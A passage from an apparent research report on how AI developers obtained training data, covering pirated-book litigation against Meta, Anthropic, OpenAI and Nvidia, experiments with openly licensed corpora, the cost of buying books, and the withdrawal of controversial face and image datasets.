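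It isn't obvious what was bothering the engineer. According to beSpacific, the messages begin with what looks like an uncomfortable joke about legal risk and become more serious. Piracy Monitor's *Employee statements claim Meta used pirated material to train LLaMA AI* describes a concern about loading pirated content from Meta's own internet addresses, which sounds at least as much like a worry about getting caught as about novelists. But PetaPixel's *Meta Discussed Using Copyrighted Content for AI Training Purposes, Lawsuit Reveals* (2025) says staff discussed the ethics of torrenting ebooks. People chatting with a colleague rarely separate ethics from the fear of getting caught, and they may well begin to feel that something is wrong by worrying about how it would look.

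Some of the emails suggest the opposite. One called Books3 and LibGen "fair use datasets", according to Piracy Monitor. The writer may have believed that Meta's use was legal, or may have just picked up the lawyers' term. The court later ruled in Meta's favor on the training, so the belief wasn't absurd.

Other claims about motive remain allegations:

- The authors say that Meta's in-house lawyers told staff to stop trying to license books and use pirated ones.
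- They say that an employee removed copyright information from LibGen's files to conceal infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). There is also a duller explanation, since people who prepare training text routinely strip out repeated notices, as Google did for C4.
- They describe employees repeatedly discussing an "illegal" strategy with lawyers, as Konnath (2025), in *Meta AI Used 'Astonishing' Load Of Pirated Works, Writers Say*, reports. Asking a lawyer shows that somebody thought there was a legal question, but not what they expected the answer to be.

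The documents also mention rivals. The writer Farrell, in a newsletter that is not a strong source, quotes a description of LibGen as "essential to meet SOTA numbers across all categories". SOTA means "state of the art", the best scores anyone has reached. Chhabria's ruling similarly opens, according to Midpage, with companies racing to develop generative AI and being "unable to resist the temptation" to use protected works.

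### Anthropic's downloads and the run it stopped

Judge Alsup's findings about Anthropic, reproduced in *Anthropic Sued for Allegedly Pirating Millions of Books to Train Claude AI*, are more precise. Ben Mann, a co-founder, downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021 and at least five million copies of books from LibGen that June. In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Mann knew the first two collections were pirated and that the company knew the third was.

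People can know that a book is pirated and still think it right to use it. Presser knew where Books3 came from and defended it in public. But Alsup also found that Anthropic could have bought books and preferred not to, because it wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog", as quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic’s piracy could make its copyright battle existential*. That reason is about convenience and doesn't depend on any view about what authors are owed.

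In a May 2026 complaint, the publisher Cognella (2026) alleges a different motive, that Anthropic turned to shadow libraries "to remain competitive in this race". This is an opponent's interpretation, and the founders could have wanted to save time even if they had no competitors.

Anthropic gave its own account in a court filing on 19 August 2026, answering a suit by Daniel Gilbert, an author who had opted out of the class settlement. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) summarises the filing. Anthropic admits that it downloaded books from LibGen in 2021 and from the Pirate Library Mirror in 2022, and says it used them in research training runs until late 2022. It says that in October 2022 it stopped a run, removed the books that came from the two sites, and started again, at a cost of about $5 million. By its account, the new run produced the first Claude model,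 and no model it has released was trained on text from LibGen.

If this is accurate, Anthropic downloaded two million books in July and decided in October not to train on them. That decision would have been made before it had a product on the market and nearly two years before authors sued it in August 2024 (the date is from Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*). It would be the clearest known case of a company acting on a doubt about pirated data without a court order.

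This statement calls for caution, though, because Anthropic made it while asking a judge to declare its copying of Gilbert's book lawful, and no court has tested it. The summary doesn't include a reason for the decision, which could have come from a lawyer's warning as easily as from sympathy for authors. Alsup found that the company kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, which suggests it worried more about the model than about having the books. Anthropic calls his view that it kept a general-purpose library "erroneous". It also says it still uses text from LibGen in a filter that blocks outputs matching existing works.

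The account doesn't cover Books3, and neither did the assurance Anthropic gave in the settlement.

### OpenAI and Nvidia

OpenAI has admitted that it used LibGen and deleted its copies in 2022. It first told the federal court in New York that it had deleted them because it was no longer using them, and later argued that its reasons were confidential between the company and its lawyers. In November 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion. The writers suing OpenAI hope these will show that it knew it was infringing copyright. The deletion alone doesn't show this, because a company might delete pirated books out of conscience, out of fear of a lawsuit, or because it had finished with them.

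Authors sued Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, in 2024 over models trained on Books3. In an amended complaint in January 2026, they alleged that Nvidia's staff had asked Anna's Archive about access to its collection, that the site had warned them the books were pirated, and that managers had approved the plan within a week. Nvidia has said that it complied with copyright law. If the allegation about the warning is true, Nvidia's managers had an unusually clear opportunity to reconsider.

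### Conviction, silence and competition

The best evidence that people sincerely thought they were right is that so many of them publicly described what they were doing, which people who are ashamed of something don't usually do. Presser gave interviews about Books3, EleutherAI published a table of missing permissions, LAION explained its methods in detail, and linguists argued about copyright on Corpora-List, an open mailing list. In most of these cases, though, the belief depended on the material being public or on the collection being open to everyone. Neither reason applies to a company that secretly downloads novels its own staff describe as pirated.

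Silence about private doubts could have kept the practice going even if few people believed in it. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group dislike a norm but each assumes the others accept it, because nobody complains. Vitak and colleagues found a hint of this. In interviews before their survey, researchers blamed other disciplines, and one said that many computer scientists "see no problem with scraping public data anywhere". But in the survey, discipline had little to do with researchers' views or practices.

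But a paper may not mention consent because its author never thought about it. That was probably common among researchers who saw themselves as testing systems rather than studying people, and it fits the 1.1 percent who raised training data unprompted in 2024. These researchers would neither have believed that collecting the data was right nor have privately doubted it. For the years before about 2016, this explanation seems at least as likely as pluralistic ignorance, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside.

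Competition can make people act against their own opinions. Suppose that a team values asking permission at $v$, that asking costs $c$, and that falling behind rivals who don't ask costs another $d$. The team will ask on its own only if

$$v > c + d$$

But a team will support a rule that makes everybody ask as long as $v > c$, since no rival would then gain by not asking. If $v$ is between $c$ and $c + d$, the team will therefore want the rule but won't ask until there is one.

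O'Donovan and colleagues asked in their survey what companies should be allowed to do, which is in effect a question about a rule. The result is what we would expect if many researchers were in that middle range. Meta's conduct fits too, since it was willing to discuss paying $100 million for licences but not to wait while it found out who owned the rights. Birhane and colleagues report that the share of highly cited papers with an author from a company rose from 24 to 55 percent in ten years, so more of the field came to work for firms with commercial rivals.

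Competition is a poor explanation of the early cases. Labeled Faces in the Wild was built as a test for everyone to share, and its makers were not racing anyone. Competition is also a flattering explanation for a company, since it puts the blame on rivals. And if Anthropic's account of October 2022 is true, at least one company in the race was able to drop millions of pirated books and restart.

The explanation probably differs between groups. Most academics who scraped public photographs and posts seem either to have thought it was acceptable or not to have thought about it. Companies that took pirated books after 2020 knew the books were pirated, and convenience and competition explain their choice better than a belief that it was right. Unspoken doubts may have played a part in both groups, but that explanation has the least evidence.

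Better surveys could test this fairly cheaply. They could ask researchers what they think of a practice, then have them guess what their colleagues think. If most guessed that their colleagues objected less than those colleagues actually did, that would be strong evidence of pluralistic ignorance. None of the three surveys asked about consent this way. A survey could also ask whether researchers would seek permission if their rivals did not, and again if their rivals had to. The difference between the answers would show how much competition matters. People who sincerely see nothing wrong with copying should answer no both times, unless they would seek permission only to obey the rule.

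The most useful evidence about the past would be messages written before anyone expected a lawsuit, such as those from the OpenAI staff who assembled the books for GPT-3 in 2020 or earlier. Anonymous reviews of dataset papers, which some conferences publish, would also help. A reviewer who asks where the photographs came from has a doubt and is willing to voice it, at least anonymously.

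## Did capable models need data taken without permission?

OpenAI told a House of Lords committee, in evidence that became public in January 2024, that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" (quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it's 'impossible' to create ChatGPT without copyrighted content*). The company argued that copyright covers nearly everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code, and that training only on public-domain books and drawings more than a century old might make "an interesting experiment".

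The sentence is probably true as worded, but it doesn't show that developers had to use text without permission. Wikipedia articles are copyrighted, but their writers let anyone reuse them on stated conditions. A developer could therefore use a lot of copyrighted text that its owners have already agreed to share.

People who say there was no other way may mean that nobody could have built any useful model with permission, that nobody could have built the best models, or that a company which asked would have fallen behind its rivals. A single decent model trained on permitted text would refute the claim about any useful model. To test the claim about the best models, somebody would have to train one very large model on permitted text and another without that restriction. The claim about rivals depends on money, time and what other companies do. OpenAI came close to making that claim when it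 later told a British government consultation on copyright that national leadership in AI was "contingent on" a policy that recognises the role of data.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

Researchers from EleutherAI, which had included Books3 in the Pile, worked with others on the most direct test. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes eight terabytes of text that is either in the public domain or openly licensed, meaning that the owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, including commercial use. The 30 sources include patents, court opinions, research papers, computer code, books published before 1929, transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos and the British parliament's Hansard (IBM used another parliament's Hansard in the 1980s).

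Much of the work went into checking licences. People often repost others' work under a licence they had no right to grant, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". They dropped several sources because they couldn't be confident that the copyright holder had chosen the licence. For web pages, they searched 52 batches of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices, then checked the thousand largest sites by hand, because a notice may cover only one picture on a page.

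To compare datasets, the team trained small models that differed only in their training text. Each had 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 28 billion tokens. The model trained on a filtered Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every test, and beat one trained on the original Pile on all but two. A model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web crawl, did best on most tests. The Common Pile model was better at school and university science but clearly worse at everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that its training text had too little about hobbies and sports and too few personal blogs. That is plausible, since few people put an open licence on their personal posts.

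They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, both called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The first beat older models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at programming. The second was competitive with Llama 2. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025, did better than both on most tests, but its makers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of permission.

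It does show a practical limit, though, because people who insist on open licences run out of fresh text much sooner than people who crawl the whole web. For the two-trillion-token run, the team reused the mixture from the shorter one, and the model read some sources up to 16 times. A model learns less each time it rereads the same text.

Other teams have since extended the approach. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) trained a model of 1.8 billion parameters entirely on the Common Pile. The model beat other open models in its size range, but trailed the Comma models and the conventionally trained ones in the comparison. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) has 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training collection contains, plus several hundred billion tokens of English, code, German and Danish. Some teams define permission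 more loosely. *MixtureVitae* (2025) calls its collection "permissive-first", but relies on a fair use argument for some government works.

By 2025, at least, it was possible to train a useful model without taking data without permission. Comma roughly matched Llama 1 and 2, which were useful enough for many researchers and companies to build on. The evidence for 2020 is weaker, because the Comma team used filters and code collections that other people made after that year. But nearly half of the Pile's training text had passed all three of its makers' tests for permission, so somebody could probably have trained a modest model on that text alone.

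Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that some of these writers may never have thought about AI training when they chose an open licence. But an open licence still gives permission in advance for any use, which is much more than the novelists in BookCorpus had given.

### What happens when a developer obeys opt-outs

A less demanding approach is to use the whole web except for sites that object. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects model performance. They took FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if it had allowed them when Common Crawl visited. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full collection and another on the reduced one, for 100 billion tokens each. They later removed 1,158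 news publishers as well.

| Training text | Average score on ten general tests |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 42.5 |
| Without sites that had opted out | 42.8 |
| Without those sites or the news publishers | 42.6 |

The model trained without opted-out data scored slightly higher, but only because of one test, WinoGrande, on which the model trained on everything did little better than guessing. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by about 0.3 points. Either way, the difference is too small to mean much.

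Fan and colleagues found a clearer loss in medicine, where several large publishers had opted out. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it further. Adding the blocked medical pages to this further training raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions about biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set covering public health and science. In a much shorter training run, the same pages didn't improve the score on the biomedical questions.

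The experiment is a good test of obeying robots.txt but a poorer test of doing without the owners' material. Other sites republish news articles, so removing a newspaper's site doesn't remove all of its text. The share of documents with a long passage matching something from the New York Times site fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent. The model was also still trained on the 92 percent of the text whose owners had not objected, and nobody had asked most of those owners for permission.

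The Swiss Apertus project used the same approach on a much larger scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The team checked the robots.txt files of the largest sites, up to a million in English and a million in other languages, and applied any block to pages collected as far back as 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest. If a site had no such file, the team treated its pages as usable.

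The scores below are averages, in percent, from the team's own comparison of the models before any training in how to answer users. MMLU, one of the seven factual tests, is a widely used set of exam questions.

| Model | General language | Factual knowledge | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 62.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
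| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

Apertus handled language about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 but did considerably worse on questions of knowledge. We would expect this if Llama had learned a lot from books, and Meta's staff had approved the use of LibGen for Llama 3. But the teams also differed in experience, methods and choice of text. About 40 percent of the Swiss team's training text was in languages other than English, which probably didn't help with exam questions in English. Given Fan and colleagues' results, the missing 8 percent is also unlikely to explain most of the gap.

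The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS (2026). Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that it narrowed the gap, but that the 70-billion-parameter model remained well behind others of its size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. An engineer at a company that uses Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. People she interviewed attributed part of the gap to restrictions on data, but also blamed a lack of computing capacity and money. One of the project's leaders, quoted in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), said it was "not about competing with frontier models".

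### Do books and newspapers make a model better?

Norway ran the best controlled test of how much copyrighted books help language models. After publishers complained to the government in 2023, the culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how much their material was worth to a language model, so that the ministry could consider a payment scheme. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models with seven billion parameters each. The "base" collection had 40 billion words and no books or newspapers controlled by publishers. The "extended" collection added these, bringing the total to 82 billion. They trained a model on each collection for the same number of steps and scored both on 28 Norwegian tasks.

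They also continued training the base model on particular kinds of material. The gains over the base model were:

| Copyrighted material added | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
| All books and newspapers, from the start | +6.73% |
| Non-fiction and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Non-fiction | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Some of these gains may come from having more text rather than better text. The base model went through its collection about three times, and the extended model about twice. The models in the lower four rows also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model they were compared with. But extra training alone can't explain the pattern, since the model trained on extra fiction got worse. That model did write more varied prose, and de la Rosa and colleagues say researchers need better ways to measure what fiction contributes, such as tests of creative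 writing.

When the team started from Mistral 7B, which had already been trained mostly on English, the copyrighted material made very little difference. Perhaps such material adds little once a model has been trained on enough text. Mistral's makers, who had not disclosed their data, may also have already used similar books.

Other evidence also suggests that books help. In *Stacked from One* (2026), researchers extending the length of text a model can handle found that models predicted text less well when Books3 was left out of their further training. They think this is because professional writers produce long, well-organised text. That is a reason to train on good books, but it doesn't show that anyone had to pirate them.

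The Norwegian team had the consent of organisations representing the rights holders, though de la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the individual creators had not agreed. After seeing the results, some rights holders wanted to reinterpret the agreements. They had been willing to allow an experiment but objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers. The team could no longer release its base models, so it removed about a billion words of newspapers and trained replacements, which performed about as well.

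### The claim about the best models

The Dutch project GPT-NL shows how much capability a developer may give up by insisting on permission. It uses only public-domain material and data "for which explicit permission" exists, according to Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026). Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), by Paul Keller, compares GPT-NL's published scores on four Dutch tests with those of Apertus, a smaller model. Apertus scored higher on all four, although it wasn't designed for Dutch. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL did barely better than guessing.

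Keller blames the project's refusal to use the open web, but acknowledges that this was not a controlled experiment. Apertus had much more text, and GPT-NL's makers still planned further training. They also had a public budget of only €13.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. They left out Wikipedia, although its licence allowed them to use it, because they feared having to release their model on the same terms.

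These experiments are weak evidence about frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time. Comma is small, and Apertus used text whose owners had merely not objected. The companies that could run such an experiment at full size haven't published one. A small effect in a model of 1.5 billion parameters might shrink in a larger one, which can learn the same fact from many places. It might also grow, because a larger model can retain rare material that a small one can't.

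It is therefore still unclear whether the best models needed data taken without permission, but the claim is much more plausible for web pages than for pirated books. Nobody has assembled tens of trillions of tokens with permission, and the Comma team was already short of text at two trillion. Developers could get books in other ways.

### Photographs of people who agreed

The best recent example of asking people before collecting their face images is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony published in *Nature* in November 2025. Sony AI says it contains more than 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people from over 80 countries and territories. The participants consented and were paid, and the project took three years, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). A Japanese summary, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2025), adds that the dataset was difficult and expensive to make.

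*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) explains that Sony made the benchmark to evaluate whether systems are fair and robust. For this, 10,000 well-documented pictures can be more useful than a million scraped ones, because the testers know who is in them. Alice Xiang, who led the research, said developers had lacked ethically sourced data even for checking whether a system was biased. According to Sony AI, some developers had given up checking.

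FHIBE shows that developers can test for bias without scraping faces, but not that they could train a strong recogniser without scraping. Microsoft's celebrity dataset had about 10 million images. At FHIBE's rate of roughly five pictures per person, Sony would have needed about two million participants to match it.

### Buying the books

Anthropic eventually bought books instead of pirating them. In February 2024, according to Judge Alsup's ruling, the company hired Tom Turvey, who had managed partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to a few publishers about licences but let those talks lapse. His team also approached distributors and retailers about buying in bulk. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand, and paid contractors to scan them.

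By a rough estimate, a company could buy and scan five million different books for $100 million, assuming $15 for each copy including delivery and $5 for scanning. That is less than the cost of training GPT-4, which Sam Altman of OpenAI said was more than $100 million, and about a tenth of the $1 billion that Dario Amodei gave in 2024 as the approximate cost of models then in training.

| Item | Cost |
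| --- | --- |
| One copy of each book, scanned | $100 million |
| The Anthropic settlement's $3,000 for each book | $15 billion |
| A large training run of about 2022 | $100 million |
| A large training run of about 2024 | $1 billion |

Buying the books would have doubled the smaller budget but added only a tenth to the larger one. If each book cost $50 to buy and scan, the total would be $250 million, a quarter of the larger budget. At $3,000 per book, the total would be fifteen times the larger budget. Anthropic could have bought the 482,460 works in the settlement for less than $10 million at $20 each, instead of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay.

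The settlement paid for past copying, so its rate isn't a market price for a licence. But publishers have asked for similar amounts. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per title for a three-year licence to a technology company, and HarperCollins would receive the same amount. Owners of forgotten books would probably accept less. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a model's training text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

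News publishers supplied GPT-NL with archives from more than 30 titles. In *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), TNO expected these to double the project's high-quality Dutch text. According to Keller, the publishers got nothing in advance and will share half of the net licence revenue, which may be very little if the model sells badly. It is also unclear what the journalists will get. Keller would rather make every company that deploys such models pay a levy and distribute the proceeds widely, but owners would then give up the right to refuse.

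With a shared collection, companies would not each have to scan the same books. Open Future, Creative Commons and the consultancy Proteus Strategies explored this idea in 2024 under the name "books data commons". It would help universities and small firms most, since $100 million is about seven times GPT-NL's whole public budget. Out-of-copyright books are easy to share, and the Common Pile already includes many of them. Newer books are harder, since Judge Alsup approved Anthropic's scanning partly because the company had not shared the scans.

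When a company buys a novel to train a model, the author still hasn't agreed to the training. She gets a royalty if the copy is new and nothing if it's second-hand, and she can't refuse the sale or, under Alsup's ruling, the training. HarperCollins's authors, by contrast, could decline the offer. Buying books makes the copying easier to defend in court, but it isn't enough if authors should be asked.

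### Keeping pace with rivals

Large companies could therefore afford a lawful source of books by 2024, and probably somewhat earlier. Piracy mostly saved them time. Anthropic downloaded its LibGen books in 2021 but didn't hire Turvey until 2024. A buyer has to find, ship and scan every volume, so a company that had waited for paper copies in 2021 might well have fallen months behind a rival that downloaded its books.

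A developer might not have lost much by leaving out pirated books. If Anthropic's account of its 2022 restart is accurate, the company trained its first Claude model without the LibGen books and still became one of the leading developers. Nobody outside the company knows how much better the model would have been with them.

The argument about rivals is stronger for web text and for small developers. Five million books of 100,000 words each contain about 670 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of what Apertus was trained on, so a company couldn't have replaced the web by buying books. A company that used only openly licensed text while its rivals crawled everything would probably have fallen behind, though nobody has measured how far.

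## Did change come from inside the field or from outside?

Between 2019 and 2024, the makers or hosts of at least seven well-known datasets withdrew them in whole or in part. Most acted within days or weeks of a public complaint, so complaints evidently worked. It is harder to say whether the field corrected itself, because some of the people complaining were machine learning researchers. Insiders here are the people who build, use and review datasets, and the conferences that publish their papers. Outsiders are everyone else who applied pressure, such as journalists, artists, copyright owners and legislators.

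### The withdrawals of 2019

Adam Harvey, the artist who had traced where face datasets came from, also read the papers that cited them to find out who used them. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) covers more than a hundred papers that used DukeMTMC, the video of about 2,000 people on Duke University's campus. More than twice as many citations came from China as from the United States. The users included several companies that sold surveillance technology to the Chinese authorities. Two Chinese military academies had also tested software on the video, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). Microsoft, IBM and the US Department of Homeland Security were involved in other papers that used it.

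On 10 April 2019 the Financial Times used Harvey's findings in an article about Microsoft's work with a Chinese military university. Microsoft took down the website of its celebrity dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, later that month, and Duke withdrew its video. Stanford's Brainwash dataset, filmed in a café, was offline by June. The removals got little notice until 6 June, when Murgia (2019) reported them in *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*.

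Microsoft never said it had done anything wrong. According to Biometric Update, it said that an employee who had since left the company had run the site. It also said that "the research challenge is over". *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) points out that this is not a common reason to remove a dataset. The University of Washington gave much the same reason when it stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020. Stanford said that one of the researchers had asked it to remove Brainwash.

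Carlo Tomasi, who led the research at Duke, was more forthcoming. He apologised in a letter to the student newspaper, *Video analysis research at Duke* (The Duke Chronicle, 2019), and explained that his group studied how objects move in video and had no interest in identifying anyone. According to Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019), the ethics board had approved indoor filming, with access to the data only on request, but Tomasi filmed outdoors and let anyone download the data, without telling the board. The university had a suitable rule, but nobody there seems to have noticed that Tomasi had broken it until an artist and a newspaper took an interest, about three years after the data came out.

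It isn't clear how much these withdrawals had to do with consent. *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* (Roberts, 2019) mentions privacy and ethical issues, but the article published just before Microsoft acted was about the Chinese military. A company may find such coverage embarrassing even if it doesn't mind how it got the photographs.

### Withdrawn data in new papers

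Taking down a website doesn't delete the copies that people have already made. Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* (2021) records that the files of MS-Celeb-1M reappeared on a torrent site in June 2019. In October, the organisers of a workshop at a leading computer vision conference offered cropped faces from the dataset for a contest with a top prize of $5,000. In November, Microsoft's own researchers posted a paper that used the dataset and released a smaller version of the dataset.

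Peng and colleagues measured how common this was. They looked for papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild or any derivative of these, such as a cropped copy, a set of extra labels or a model trained on the pictures. They then read 946 of the papers to see which had used the data. For the two withdrawn datasets, they read about a fifth of the papers they had found and counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020. Scaling up by five gives roughly 270 and 365 uses in the year after the withdrawals.

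Some of these researchers had probably finished their experiments before April 2019. But conference papers usually go to reviewers only about six months before they appear, so this can't account for most of the papers. Peng and colleagues also missed an unknown number of derivatives, so their counts are, if anything, too low.

In a separate count, Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, found 135 papers that used the DukeMTMC video or its derivatives, and at least 116 of them used derivatives. The most popular derivative was a set of cropped pictures for testing whether a program can recognise the same pedestrian on another camera. A student who downloaded that set had no reason to visit Duke's page, and would have found an error message there instead of an explanation. Microsoft's page contained only filler text. Peng and colleagues argue that the makers' silence left some users confused.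 That is a fair excuse for those users, but a weaker one for reviewers at the field's leading conferences, who could have known about the press coverage and accepted the papers anyway.

The licences did not hold people back either. Microsoft had allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for non-commercial research, but of the 21 code repositories with models trained on it, 18 had the models under licences that allow commercial use. One person in an online discussion wrote that everybody assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

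Peng and colleagues compared this to how scientists keep citing retracted papers, and proposed similar remedies. They suggested that makers say clearly when people should stop using a dataset, and that conferences require authors to check whether the data they used has been withdrawn. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, later adopted a code of ethics under which researchers should no longer use a dataset its makers have taken down, except to audit or criticise it.

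### ImageNet and Tiny Images

ImageNet and Tiny Images took their labels from WordNet, which contains racial and sexual slurs. Anyone could have looked these up in 2009, and Peng and colleagues think people would have found them offensive then too. They suggest three reasons why a critique took ten years to appear: the public had become more worried about machine learning, researchers felt more responsible for their datasets, and critical work had become easier to publish, partly because a conference on fairness and accountability started in 2018.

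Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen published their essay on ImageNet's categories of people in September 2019, alongside an exhibition. Within a week, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures. Paullada and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the essay, but the team said it had already been studying the problem for about a year. The work seems to have started inside the field, though the publicity probably affected when the team announced it.

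The makers of Tiny Images had used the same word list, and they left their dataset up for another nine months. They withdrew it within days of Prabhu and Birhane's paper, which named it. By then it had been available for twelve years, and the paper describing it had more than 1,700 citations, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research*. One of the makers, Antonio Torralba, told the technology site The Register that "we should have manually screened" the pictures, as quoted in HOLO's *MIT Apologizes, Takes Down Offensive AI-Training Dataset* (2020). The withdrawal is the clearest case of researchers persuading other researchers, although a journalist was involved as well.

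ImageNet's team went further in 2021 and blurred the faces in the pictures used for its competition. Models trained on the blurred pictures lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

### Books3 and LAION-5B

The makers of the Pile wrote in January 2021 that the writers whose books were in Books3 had not consented, but kept distributing the books. In the summer of 2023 Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, found about 150 of its members' titles in the collection. Gizmodo reports that the group sent a formal takedown demand under American copyright law to The Eye, which hosted the files, and The Eye complied. The group also wrote to EleutherAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Both referred it to The Eye. Shawn Presser, who had made Books3, then posted two new download links.

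Insiders had known about the problem for two and a half years, and the main copy came down only after a rights holder made a legal demand. The Eye says it regularly complies with valid requests, so an earlier demand might have worked, but few authors can have known they had a reason to make one.

LAION-5B, the list of image links, also came with a warning, because in October 2021 Abeba Birhane and two colleagues had criticised the contents of LAION's previous release. In December 2023 David Thiel, who studied online abuse at Stanford, reported that LAION-5B linked to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took it offline. In August 2024 LAION released a version without the links that people had identified.

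Possessing such images is a crime almost everywhere, so LAION had little choice. It was less willing to act on material that was only private. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed, one of the dataset's makers replied that this was up to the website hosting the pictures.

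The delays below run from the first public warning about the dataset's main problem to the removal or, for ImageNet, the announcement of one.

| Dataset | First warning | Trigger | Delay | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | Harvey's research, 2019 | Financial Times article, April 2019 | Weeks at most | Website gone; copies and derivatives still in use |
| DukeMTMC (2016) | Harvey's research, 2019 | The same coverage | Weeks at most | Withdrawn with an apology; derivatives still in use |
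| Brainwash (2015) | Harvey's research, 2019 | The same coverage, then a researcher's request | Under two months from the coverage | Withdrawn |
| ImageNet's people (2009) | Crawford and Paglen, September 2019 | Their essay and exhibition | Days | About 600,000 pictures marked for removal |
| Tiny Images (2008) | Crawford and Paglen on the same word list, September 2019 | Prabhu and Birhane, June 2020 | Nine months | Withdrawn with an apology |
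| Books3 (2020) | The Pile's own table, January 2021 | Rights Alliance's demand, summer 2023 | Two and a half years | Main copy gone; others posted |
| LAION-5B (2022) | Birhane and colleagues on an earlier release, October 2021 | Thiel's report, December 2023 | 26 months | Offline for eight months; cleaned list released |

The short delays are a little misleading, because critics had been making the general case about public data since 2004, and several of these datasets were years old before anyone examined them closely.

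### What conferences and journals did

Within the field, conferences have the most power, since researchers need them to publish. For *Building Better Datasets* (2024), Orr and Crawford interviewed 18 people in the summer of 2022 who had made prominent datasets, including C4, Common Crawl and LAION. One said that "there's no real guidelines" for handling problems such as privacy and copyright, so each team worked out its own answers. Several praised NeurIPS for starting a track in 2021 for papers on datasets and benchmarks.

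In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. The next year it added a checklist on which authors reported whether they had discussed how they obtained consent from the people in their data. They could answer no if they explained why. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a separate group for an ethics review.

In *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2024) read 238 papers from the new track's first three years to see what the track had achieved.

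| Practice | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Included a datasheet, 2021 | 48% |
| Included a datasheet, 2022 | 62% |
| Included a datasheet, 2023 | 53% |
| Discussed ethics or possible harms, all years | 40% |
| Gave no licence that the reviewers could find, all years | 15% |

The fall in datasheets after 2022 could easily be chance, since each figure rests on about 80 papers. Some teams may also have published a datasheet outside the submission. Uptake seems to have settled at around half, in a venue that encouraged this kind of documentation. That is still a large change from 2018, when hardly anyone wrote datasheets. Gebru and colleagues, who proposed them, acknowledged that they would mean extra work for dataset makers, so it is unlikely that half of these teams would have written one without the conference's encouragement.

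The track did much less about consent. More than half of the papers drew on data that others had already collected, mostly from public sources. Wu and colleagues found that when authors discussed privacy, they usually meant removing names, faces or number plates, and rarely their obligations to the people who had supplied the data. In 2022 the track named the LAION-5B paper one of its two outstanding papers, although LAION's makers had written that they notified nobody in the pictures. The track rewarded open documentation, which they had provided.

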